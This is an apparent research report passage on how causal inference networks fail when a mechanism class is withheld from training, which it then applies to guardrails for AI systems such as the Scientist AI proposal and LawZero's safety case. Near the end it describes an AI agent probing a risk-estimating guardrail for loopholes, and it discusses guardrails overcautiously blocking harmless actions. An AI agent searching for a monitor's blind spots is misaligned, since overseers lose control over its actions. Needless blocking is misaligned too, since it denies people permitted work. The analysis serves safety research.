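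Suppose a detector raises an alarm on dataset D with probability r(D). Its alarm rate in a given world is the average of r(D) over the datasets that world produces. If a withheld world and a world in the prior produce datasets with the same distribution, their alarm rates are equal, so the detector flags the withheld world exactly as often as it raises false alarms on the world in the prior. A larger network or a better distance measure can't change this.

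All four kinds of withheld class include some worlds that a detector could catch and others that it couldn't.

| Withheld class | Detectable with enough data | Undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A parabola, if the prior has only straight lines | The nonlinear Gumbel model, if the prior has the linear one |
| Noise | Uniform noise, if the prior has only linear Gaussian worlds | Heavy tails, until an extreme value occurs |
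| Hidden confounders | A non-Gaussian confounder, if the prior has only linear worlds | A linear Gaussian confounder of two variables |
| Feedback loops | The two-variable loop with uniform noise | The same loop with Gaussian noise |

Noise is the most favorable case because more data will eventually reveal a heavy tail. Sample size makes no difference in the other three undetectable cases.

Larger graphs give a detector more to work with. Let Z cause X, let W cause Y, and let a hidden H cause both X and Y:

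X = Z + H + N₁

Y = W + H + N₂

where all the terms on the right are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are correlated, but Z is independent of Y, and W is independent of X. A world without hidden variables can produce the same distribution:

Y = 0.5X − 0.5Z + W + noise

Here Z raises Y through X and lowers Y directly, and the two effects cancel exactly. A prior that draws coefficients at random will almost never produce this, so a detector could reasonably flag the dataset as atypical.

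Detection also depends on how restrictive the prior is. If the equation for Y can be any function of X and noise, a world where X causes Y can produce any joint distribution of X and Y. A model can therefore detect a confounder or loop between two variables only if the prior rules out some functions. The fifth family of equations in *DAG-FM* allows almost any function, so it protects against unfamiliar equations but hides some confounders and loops.

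### Interventions and changing environments

Experiments can distinguish worlds that observation can't. The four two-variable worlds at the start produce identical observational data but respond differently to a pair of interventions.

| World | Average of Y under do(X = 2) | Average of X under do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 1.6 |
| A hidden H causes both | 0 | 0 |
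| X and Y cause each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |

About 100 measurements under each intervention would be enough, because the standard error of each average would be at most 0.1.

Often nobody has recorded exactly what an experiment changed. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) handles this by stacking the datasets and adding a column for each experiment, with 1 in the rows from that experiment and 0 elsewhere. The method treats each column as a variable that can influence the system but is not influenced by it. The arrows from a column to other variables then show what that experiment changed, and they help determine the direction of other arrows. The method assumes there are no hidden confounders, so it does not cover that mechanism class.

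Data from two environments can reveal a confounder without a deliberate experiment. In the earlier drug example, severity U influences both the dose X and the symptoms Y, the dose has no effect, and the regression slope is 0.5. Suppose a second hospital sets doses more erratically, so that N₁ has a variance of 3 instead of 1. This raises the variance of X from 2 to 4 and lowers the slope to 0.25. If X caused Y without confounding, the slope would be the same in both hospitals. With 1,000 patients in each, the difference between the slopes is about seven standard errors.

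The two slopes even identify the effect. In this linear model the slope is b + k/Var(X), where b is the effect and k is the covariance that severity creates:

0.5 = b + k/2

0.25 = b + k/4

The solution is k = 1 and b = 0, and the 95% interval for b runs from about −0.10 to 0.10. This calculation works only if N₁ is the only thing that differs between the hospitals. If severity also varied more in the second hospital, the calculation would give a wrong answer.

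### Learning the error from real data

When the only data are observational, one can still try to make the network's posterior more cautious. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, propose robust variational neural posterior estimation (RVNP), which learns how far the simulator is from reality:

1. Train one network to imitate the simulator and another to infer the simulator's parameters.
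2. Collect many real observations of the same kind, for example many epidemics. Nobody needs to know their true parameters.
3. Assume that each real observation equals a simulated one plus a Gaussian error. Fit the size and shape of the error, together with the posterior, so that the real observations become as probable as possible.
4. Freeze the error model, add such errors to the simulated data, and train the posterior network further on the result.

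In the "local" version, which they recommend, the error can vary with the parameters.

They tested it on tasks in which the simulator differed from reality in a known way. The score is the difference between actual and stated coverage, averaged over all levels from 0 to 100%. Zero is ideal, positive values mean the intervals are too wide, and −0.5 means they never contain the truth. The table also includes two competing correction methods, noisy training and self-consistency. Noisy training adds random errors to the simulated data, some of them very large. The next subsection covers self-consistency.

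| Task and what the simulator gets wrong | Standard network | Noisy training | Self-consistency | RVNP, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor cells: dead cells missing from the core | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic: late reports at weekends | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum: measurement noise too small | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Starlight: an unusual group of stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.01 |
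| Pendulum: no damping | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Epidemic: nothing | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.13 |

RVNP restored coverage in the first four rows, two of which involve a real mechanism that the simulator lacks. It did so without discarding most of the information. In the epidemic task, it learned large errors for only two of the six summary numbers, so the other four could still narrow the estimate.

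It failed completely on the damped pendulum, whose swings shrink by almost two thirds over ten seconds. In the summaries, a damped pendulum with an amplitude of 8 looks much like an undamped one with an amplitude of about 5, which is well within the prior, so there is little sign that anything is wrong. A Gaussian error centered on zero also can't represent a systematic reduction. The full record of 200 positions would show the swings shrinking, so this mechanism is detectable in principle, but training had never required the summary network to record that feature.

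For the linear Gaussian confounder, even a perfect summary wouldn't help, because the simulator already reproduces the data exactly. The best-fitting error is therefore zero, and the interval stays at 0.45 to 0.55.

RVNP has other drawbacks. It took 23 to 26 minutes to train, compared with 6 or 7 for the standard network, and it produced intervals that were somewhat too wide when the simulator was right. It also needs a collection of real observations. O'Callaghan and colleagues used 10,000 and report stable results above about 100, although roughly 10 were enough in the tumor task.

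### Self-consistency on unlabeled data

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

log P(D | θ) + log P(θ) − log P(θ | D) = log P(D)

The right-hand side doesn't contain θ, so the left-hand side must be the same for every parameter value. If the left-hand side varies when the network's output replaces the exact posterior, the output must be wrong. Self-consistency training computes the left-hand side at several parameter values for each real dataset and adds the variance of the results to the loss. This needs no correct answers, so the network can train on the data it will be used on.

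In the earlier coin example, the tosses of the fair coin were about 800 times more likely under the 60% coin than under the 30% coin. Suppose a network gives each coin a probability of one half. The left-hand side then differs by log 800, or 6.7, between the two coins, and the loss penalizes the network until it puts more than 99.8% on the 60% coin. This corrects the network's answer to the posterior under the prior, but that posterior is the collapse described earlier, and the original even split would have been more useful.

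The results in the table fit this account. Self-consistency left coverage about as poor as before in four of the five misspecified tasks and made it worse in the fifth. The average error, on a standardized scale, fell slightly for the noisy pendulum, from 0.06 to 0.05, but rose from 0.67 to 1.13 for the epidemic and from 1.58 to 5.84 for starlight.

The starlight result is surprising because the simulator's physics was correct and only the mix of stars had changed, and self-consistency ought to fix that kind of error. The cause may be the likelihood, which came from a network trained on few similar stars. When the likelihood is inaccurate, minimizing the loss can lead towards a wrong answer. O'Callaghan and colleagues also ran this comparison with their own version of the method, so the method's developers might have got better results.

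### Training on worlds fitted to the dataset

Test-time training gives up the fixed training prior. Deng and colleagues build a new one for each dataset and train a fresh graph network on it:

1. Start from a graph that a conventional algorithm finds in the dataset.
2. Add, delete or reverse one arrow at a time, for 2,000 steps. A score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra arrows influences which changes to keep.
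3. Take the graphs from the last 200 steps. For each one, fit the equations and the noise to the real dataset, then simulate a new dataset from the result.
4. Train AVICI on these 200 pairs of graphs and datasets, and apply it to the real dataset.

The table compares this with the released version of AVICI, using the AUROC for finding arrows. The gene data come from a simulator of gene regulation.

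| Test data | Released AVICI | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier curves, Gaussian noise | 97.8 | 91.8 |
| Polynomials, Gaussian noise | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 75.6 | 86.3 |
| Sachs proteins | 62.3 | 78.9 |
| Simulated genes | 65.4 | 80.1 |

Accuracy improved most on data unlike AVICI's original training data. On the protein data, the starting graph scored 61.8, the best graph in the search 66.6 and the trained network 78.9, so most of the gain came from the last step, training the network. But this is one dataset with 11 variables, and the result depends on the starting point. The method scored only 58.6 when it started from a random graph, or 71.9 with a longer search.

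Deng and colleagues didn't measure coverage or calibration, and there are reasons to doubt that the method restores either. The 200 graphs are successive steps of one search, so they resemble one another. If all of them contain the same wrong arrow, the network will learn to predict it with complete confidence. The graphs also aren't draws from a posterior, because the search accepts changes based on the ratio of two scores, while a sampler would need the ratio of two probabilities.

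The data also cannot settle the choice of graph. Adding about ten unnecessary arrows to a true graph with about 26 arrows changed the measure of fit by less than 4%, but training on such graphs lowered the AUROC from 100 to 91. The choice therefore depends heavily on the penalty for extra arrows, which is an assumption.

Every candidate world is acyclic and contains only the recorded variables. The method can therefore adapt to unseen equations and noise but not to hidden confounders or feedback loops. It also lacks the speed of amortized inference, taking about half an hour for 10 variables and two hours for 30.

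Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to experimental data, but they train the network to predict only the features of the graph that the data can determine and to leave the other edges undirected. If no variables are hidden, as they assume, the network doesn't have to guess between equivalent graphs.

### Replacing the likelihood

A generalized Bayesian posterior avoids modeling the whole data-generating process. It puts a prior directly on the effect θ and updates it with a loss, which measures how badly each value of θ fits:

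q(θ | D) ∝ exp(−ω × n × loss(θ)) × prior(θ)

Here n is the number of observations and ω sets how much weight the data get. Ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case where the loss is the average negative log-likelihood and ω is 1.

The one-step correction averages one value per person. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss as half the average squared distance between these values and θ. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal, centered on the average of the values, with variance 1/(ωn). Setting ω to one over the variance of the values makes the posterior's credible intervals as wide as conventional confidence intervals.

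They compared it with ordinary Bayesian inference on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, first with a correct model of the outcome and then with a wrong one. The model of who receives treatment was correct in both cases.

| Method | Coverage, correct outcome model | Coverage, wrong outcome model | Mean squared error, wrong outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 93.2% | 0.6% | 0.157 |
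| Generalized Bayes | 93.2% | 96.8% | 0.023 |

This does restore coverage when one equation has the wrong form, for the same reason as in the relapse example, where the treatment probabilities let the correction remove the error in the predicted relapse rates. If both models are wrong, coverage is not guaranteed. Even with flexible models for both, coverage fell to 58% in one of nine other simulations, where some kinds of people almost always or almost never received treatment. That figure comes from only 50 datasets, but no choice of ω fixed the problem.

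Like the one-step correction, the method can't remove the bias from a hidden confounder. It also doesn't produce a causal graph. It fits the two supporting models from scratch on each dataset, although a pretrained network could supply them.

### Broadening the prior

The most direct fix is to add the missing class to the simulator, which improved accuracy in the experiments of Montagna and colleagues. This can also restore coverage, because the exact posterior under a broader prior accounts for the added class. How well this works depends on whether the data can distinguish the new class from the old ones.

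If the missing mechanism class can be included in the prior, a small share is enough in theory, and including it unnecessarily does little harm. Moving 10% of the prior to curves lowers the prior probability of the straight-line worlds by a tenth, which a few observations make up for. The practical difficulty is covering every combination of mechanisms in training. Suppose a simulator combines 16 families of equations, 5 of noise and 4 of graphs, each with or without confounders and with or without loops. That makes 1,280 combinations, so a run of 15,000 datasets would contain an average of about 12 for each.

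If the data can't distinguish the classes, the share given to the new one determines the answer. In the confounding example, the interval reached the true effect only at a share of about 16%. A prior that included every conceivable confounder, loop and equation would rarely be wrong, but it would seldom determine a causal direction from observational data alone.

One way to handle this is to let the user choose the share. Kühmichel and colleagues describe networks that take a setting of the prior, such as its width, as an extra input. The setting varies across the simulated training datasets. After training, the user can change it and immediately obtain the new posterior, much as one varies Γ in a sensitivity analysis. With such a network, a user could conclude that an effect is positive unless the prior probability of confounding is above 16%.

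Any mechanism class that the simulator leaves out has a prior probability of zero, however many other classes the simulator includes. A network trained on hidden confounders and nonlinear functions is no better prepared for a feedback loop, unless the loop produces data that one of the causal models in its training set could also have produced.

### An allowance for unknown mechanisms

An analyst can also reserve some probability for mechanisms that nobody has specified. The simplest version mixes the network's posterior q with a wide distribution:

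final posterior = (1 − ε) × q + ε × wide distribution

The posterior in the confounding example is centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.027, and we can use a standard normal as the wide distribution.

| Allowance ε | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2% | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| 10% | −0.67 to 0.67 |
| 20% | −1.15 to 1.15 |

An allowance of 2% hardly changes the interval, but one of 10% makes it thirteen times as wide. The allowance can restore coverage on any withheld class, including those that no detector could find, but only if ε is large enough and the wide distribution extends to the true effect. It also widens every interval, even when no mechanism class is missing.

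The success of noisy training depends heavily on the form of the errors added. O'Callaghan and colleagues used the same mixture of tiny and very large errors in every task, which gave perfect average coverage for tumor cells but almost none for starlight.

When the missing class leaves no trace in the dataset, the data can't determine the size of ε. One could get a first estimate by withholding each known class in turn, recording how often the intervals miss, and choosing an ε that would have covered those misses. This assumes that unknown classes are as common as the known ones and cause as much error, which is probably optimistic, since researchers tend to notice common mechanisms first.

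Better evidence would come from past analyses that later experiments checked. Suppose that 3 of 40 such analyses missed the true effect because of a mechanism that nobody had modeled. The estimated rate is 7.5%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20%. At 1.6% the allowance barely matters, but at 20% the effect could be anywhere from −1.15 to 1.15.

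## What can these tests say about unprecedented catastrophes?

Some possible catastrophes would happen through a mechanism that no dataset has recorded. Nobody has data on an AI system permanently escaping human control, for example, so anyone who puts a probability on it must use a causal model built from other events. If that model lacks the relevant mechanism, its user is in the same position as a network tested on a mechanism class that was withheld from its training.

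In the hidden-confounder example, the estimated probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on whether the model allows for confounding. Suppose a catastrophe follows if the effect of X on Y exceeds 1. The model without confounding estimates the effect at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.027, so the threshold is 18 standard deviations away and the probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 10⁷⁴. From the same data, the model that allows a confounding bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives about 16%. A true effect of 1.2, which is above the threshold, would have produced exactly these data if the bias were −0.7. For a single event like this, widening appears as a higher probability of catastrophe and collapse as a tiny one.

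### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using estimates of this kind to decide which actions other AI systems may take. The proposed "Scientist AI" would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories and weights each one by its posterior probability, with a prior that favors short theories (in the usual version, each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior). Its inference machine, a neural network, then estimates the probability of any answer to any question by averaging over the theories. Used as a guardrail, the system would block an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold.

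This is amortized causal inference with a learned simulator. The inference machine would train largely on synthetic data from the world model, so the world model's theories act as its training prior.

Averaging over theories protects against one kind of overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action has a 20% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The Scientist AI should output 10%, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way could settle on either theory and output 20% or zero. This protection works only if the average includes the theory that predicts possible harm.

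Bengio and colleagues suggest that synthetic data can help with situations unlike the training data, because it can include scenarios that are rare in real records but critical in high-risk situations. That should help with new combinations of familiar mechanisms. A world model with theories of epidemics and power grids could simulate a blackout during a pandemic, even if none has ever happened, but it couldn't simulate a mechanism that is missing from all its theories.

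The proposal sets no limit on the length of a theory, so every mechanism that can be written down has some prior probability. In practice, this gives little protection against a mechanism that has left no trace in the data. If the mechanism takes 20 extra bits to describe, a theory that includes it starts out about a million times less probable than the same theory without it, and the data don't change that ratio. The inference machine's training would also be unlikely to include the mechanism. Bengio and colleagues add that the methods for approximating a posterior over theories have so far worked only on short theories in specific domains.

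### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, released a formal safety case for the predictor at the heart of this design. The main theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random predictors almost never make. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Nobody can yet compute either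 number directly.

For unprecedented catastrophes, the definition of "dangerous" matters more than the size of the bound. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the probability of harm, as calculated from the exact posterior, by more than a set limit. If the posterior misses a hazard, a deployment that would cause a disaster counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues write that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, and they assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from its scope.

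Two of the formal requirements concern unseen mechanisms: the set of causal models must contain at least one correct model, and the prior must give every model in the set a positive probability. The defense is that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. The ideal posterior therefore has no held-out mechanism class, though the trained network may still have one.

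The other requirement is that every future variable shares its mechanism with some past variable. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics meet this requirement. But nobody can forecast a society's response to a new technology from the laws of physics, so a practical predictor needs coarser mechanisms, such as how institutions react under pressure. An unprecedented catastrophe may well involve a coarse mechanism with no past counterpart.

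The safety case also includes the argument that, with enough computation, confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become very rare among the questions users actually ask. If one question in a million concerns a new kind of catastrophe, the predictor could be overconfident on all of those questions and still have a failure rate of one in a million. Bengio and colleagues compare such cases to well-established scientific theories that fail when tested under new conditions.

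### A bound that needs the true theory

A guardrail can also use the most pessimistic plausible theory instead of the average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove that this gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The version that allows the data to depend on earlier observations works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
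2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds this figure, however long the process runs. This is because, when the true theory generates the data, its posterior has at most a δ chance of ever dropping below δ times its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, step 2 keeps the true theory, so the maximum in step 3 is at least the true probability of harm.

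Suppose three theories remain after some data.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Kept at α = 0.05? | Kept at α = 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1% | 50% | No | Yes |

The average over the theories is about 0.7%. The cautious figure is 1% with the larger α and 50% with the smaller one. The right choice of α depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that prior is 1%, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.0005. If it is one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and the guardrail has to include some extremely improbable theories.

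The prior is zero on a held-out class, so the guarantee would require a negative α and no longer holds. With independent data, the cautious figure will eventually be at least as high as the probability of harm under the theory closest to the truth, but the true probability of harm can be higher.

Bengio and colleagues also tested the guardrails in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. Each option had some of ten features. Any of these features might or might not add to the reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start. A 95% guarantee therefore needs α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At large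 values of α, as with average calibration, the overall results were better than those for dangerous actions. The guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem requires across all actions, but it tended to underestimate the harm of actions with a true 50% chance of explosion.

The true theory was always among the 1,024. The code is public, so a held-out version would be easy to run. One could delete every theory in which a particular feature adds to the reward, then test the guardrail in worlds where that feature does add to it.

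### The chance that the model is wrong

Without a guarantee, one can still put a rough number on the possibility that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

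P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Take a model that puts the risk at 1 in a million. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of error. Refining the model until it gives 1 in a billion would lower the total only to 10 in a million. Reducing the 1% would be far more useful.

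Ord and colleagues accept that a wrong model could just as easily overstate a moderate probability as understate it. But when a model gives 1 in a million, the true probability can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this argument to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that critics feared might create a black hole. A physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that his reasoning was flawed, combined with a one-in-a-billion risk if it was, gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

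The 1% figure is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety analysis for an earlier collider, which put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated annual risk.

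In two of their historical cases, a model lacked a mechanism, as it would when tested on a held-out class. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out radioactive heating. The bomb's designers could have included the missing reaction because they understood the underlying theory, but Kelvin couldn't have included radioactive heating because nobody had discovered it.

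A second, independent argument helps a lot. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1 time in 10,000, and the total in the example falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. But two networks trained on the same simulator are not independent, because both lack any mechanism the simulator leaves out. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that no mechanism is missing.

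### What passing the tests would show

Held-out tests bear on one part of P(not A): how often an estimator stays confident when the true mechanism is missing. Call a class a failure if the estimator collapses on it, and let f be the share of all classes on which it fails. If the test classes are independent random draws, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

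f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Classes tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if an estimator passed on all four kinds of mechanism in this report, the results would thus not rule out a failure rate above one half. Adding more datasets per class doesn't change this, because n is the number of classes. A single failure raises the number of classes needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 93.

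To see what these bounds would mean for a risk estimate, suppose there is a 10% chance that the mechanism behind some catastrophe is missing from the estimator's prior. If it is missing, the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The estimator gives 1 in a million whenever nothing is missing, and also whenever it collapses. Someone who receives the answer "1 in a million" should then believe the following:

| Failure rate on missing mechanisms | Chance that a mechanism is missing, given the low estimate | Total risk |
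|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 101 in a million |
| 26% | 2.8% | 29 in a million |
| 5% | 0.6% | 6.5 in a million |

Passing 59 classes would be an achievement, but the total at the upper bound would still be more than six times the estimate.

All of this assumes that nature's unknown mechanisms are drawn from the same pool as the designers' test classes, which is hard to believe. Designers can only withhold a class that they know about and can simulate. Kelvin could have tested his methods on every source of heat he knew of and still not have tested them on radioactivity. The classes in a test suite also tend to be mathematically convenient, and many overlap. For instance, CausalArena's 16 families of equations are unlikely to count as 16 independent draws, because a network may well fail on several kinds of smooth curve for the same reason.

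An agent might also learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem for the oracle. If the guardrail misjudges 1% of harmful plans, an agent that can try 300 unrelated ones has a 95% chance of finding one that gets through. A failure rate measured on random classes doesn't describe the risk from an agent that searches for the estimator's mistakes.

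Castle Bravo is some evidence that these tests can help with unprecedented catastrophes. The reaction missing from its yield prediction was of a familiar type, and withholding each known reaction in turn might have shown how sensitive the prediction was to such an omission. Some real surprises do involve the kinds of mechanism that test designers would think to withhold, but nobody knows what share.

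The tests remain useful even if the assumption is false, because a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose the test classes are easier than nature's, so that a robust estimator fails on 1% of them and a fragile one on only 10%. The robust estimator then has a 90% chance of passing ten tests in a row and the fragile one has a 35% chance, so ten passes favor robustness by a factor of 2.6. A single failure favors fragility by a factor of 10. An estimator that fails on a simple mechanism its own designers thought of is unlikely to do better on one that nobody has thought of. The same asymmetry appears in the safety case, where Bengio and colleagues say that searching for dangerous predictors could refute their claim that such predictors are rare, but could not certify it.

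Some failures can be predicted without an experiment. For example, a network trained only on data without confounding will fail when tested on a linear Gaussian confounder. A developer who reports that such a network passed this test should explain where the extra uncertainty came from.

### An estimator that is always alarmed

A useless estimator can easily pass every test of this kind. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its estimator gives 5% for everything unfamiliar. The guardrail never misses a new hazard. But if the true risk of an unfamiliar action is 1 in 1,000, it also blocks 999 harmless actions for each harmful one, and users can't use its estimates to distinguish them. In the bandit experiment, the guardrail with the smallest α behaved much like this. Bengio and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as the first of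 their open problems, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

In a held-out test, we can detect this fault by using the comparison model, but no such model exists for a mechanism that nobody has thought of. We can therefore check that an estimator doesn't widen its uncertainty needlessly on known classes, but we can't say how much it should do so on unknown ones.

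The model-error argument faces a similar complaint, that it would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because no argument can completely rule out destroying the world by some unknown route. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This answer works less well for a new technology than for a pencil, because the technology creates conditions that would not otherwise exist and so has more ways to go wrong than leaving things as they are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same complaint about tiny probabilities of AI disaster and replies that the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny. That may be a good reason to take the overall risk seriously, but it doesn't help a guardrail choose between two unfamiliar actions.

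LawZero's guardrail withholds an answer only if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it, so dangers that are the same either way don't affect the decision. However, the safety case assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which can be false in an emergency. Refusing to assess an untested vaccine during a deadly epidemic, for example, carries its own risk. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

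### How well calibrated are general AI models?

In the short term, the 2025 proposal would build its guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, so the calibration of such models matters here too. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve of them as data analysts. Each task consisted of a story about some real-world subject, a table of data generated by a hidden SCM, and a question. The models could write and run code. One set of 100 tasks imitated the mix found in real datasets, and a harder set of 200 had noisier measurements. Each model was run three times on both sets.

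The models' 95% intervals for average treatment effects contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both exams. About three quarters of the misses were intervals centred near the truth but too narrow to contain it. The story describes the causal structure, including any hidden confounder, and every model recovered that structure almost perfectly, so these misses are not failures on a held-out class. Part of the difficulty was that the tables often replaced important variables with several noisy measurements, and ignoring some of that noise makes an interval too narrow. The models were therefore overconfident even when no mechanism was missing, and a missing one would normally make this worse.

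They also often answered when they should have abstained. Even models that got nearly every identifiable question right abstained on only about half of the questions where the data couldn't identify an effect. The most common reasoning error was to treat an effect as identifiable when the causal graph didn't support it. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on both exams, 96% and 90%, but came fourth overall on the harder one because of its weak intervals.

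The long-term design avoids starting from a pretrained language model, so these results don't transfer to it directly. They are still a reason to test the short-term guardrail for ordinary overconfidence first. If its intervals are too narrow even when the story names every mechanism, a failure on a held-out mechanism class would be hard to interpret.

### Can a system that never acts learn about causes?

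One objection to the whole proposal is that causal knowledge requires intervention. For example, only an experiment can distinguish the four two-variable worlds. A predictor that never acts would so seem unable to discover the mechanisms it lacks, and a competitive AI system would have to run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes.

Bengio and colleagues reply in the safety case that the predictor need not act itself. Human researchers or separate, auditable software can run the experiments, and the results can be added to the dataset for the next round of training. The 2025 proposal adds that such a system could help design the experiments, because its probabilities show where competing theories disagree. Bengio and colleagues rule out training the predictor on the downstream results of its own actions, because this would bring back the incentives that the design tries to remove.

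This seems to answer the objection for ordinary science. The predictor needs interventional data, but the posterior doesn't depend on who collected them. However, a system that chooses experiments by looking for disagreement among its theories will not choose one to test a mechanism that none of them contains. Someone has to run some experiments just because nobody has tried them, and compare the results with the predictions.

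The only decisive test of a possible catastrophe may be to let it happen. Researchers can test parts of the process or small-scale versions, but those tests help only if the mechanism stays the same at full scale. Sometimes natural events already provide evidence. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider reaches, and these bodies are still there. This suggests that collider collisions are safe, and the evidence is strong because it doesn't depend on listing every way a collision could go wrong.

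But in 2005, when the earlier collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Observers can only exist where their planet has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth whether such disasters are impossible or merely haven't happened here yet. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and still found a very low risk, less than 1 in a trillion per year. There is no comparable natural record for an AI system more capable than the people overseeing it.
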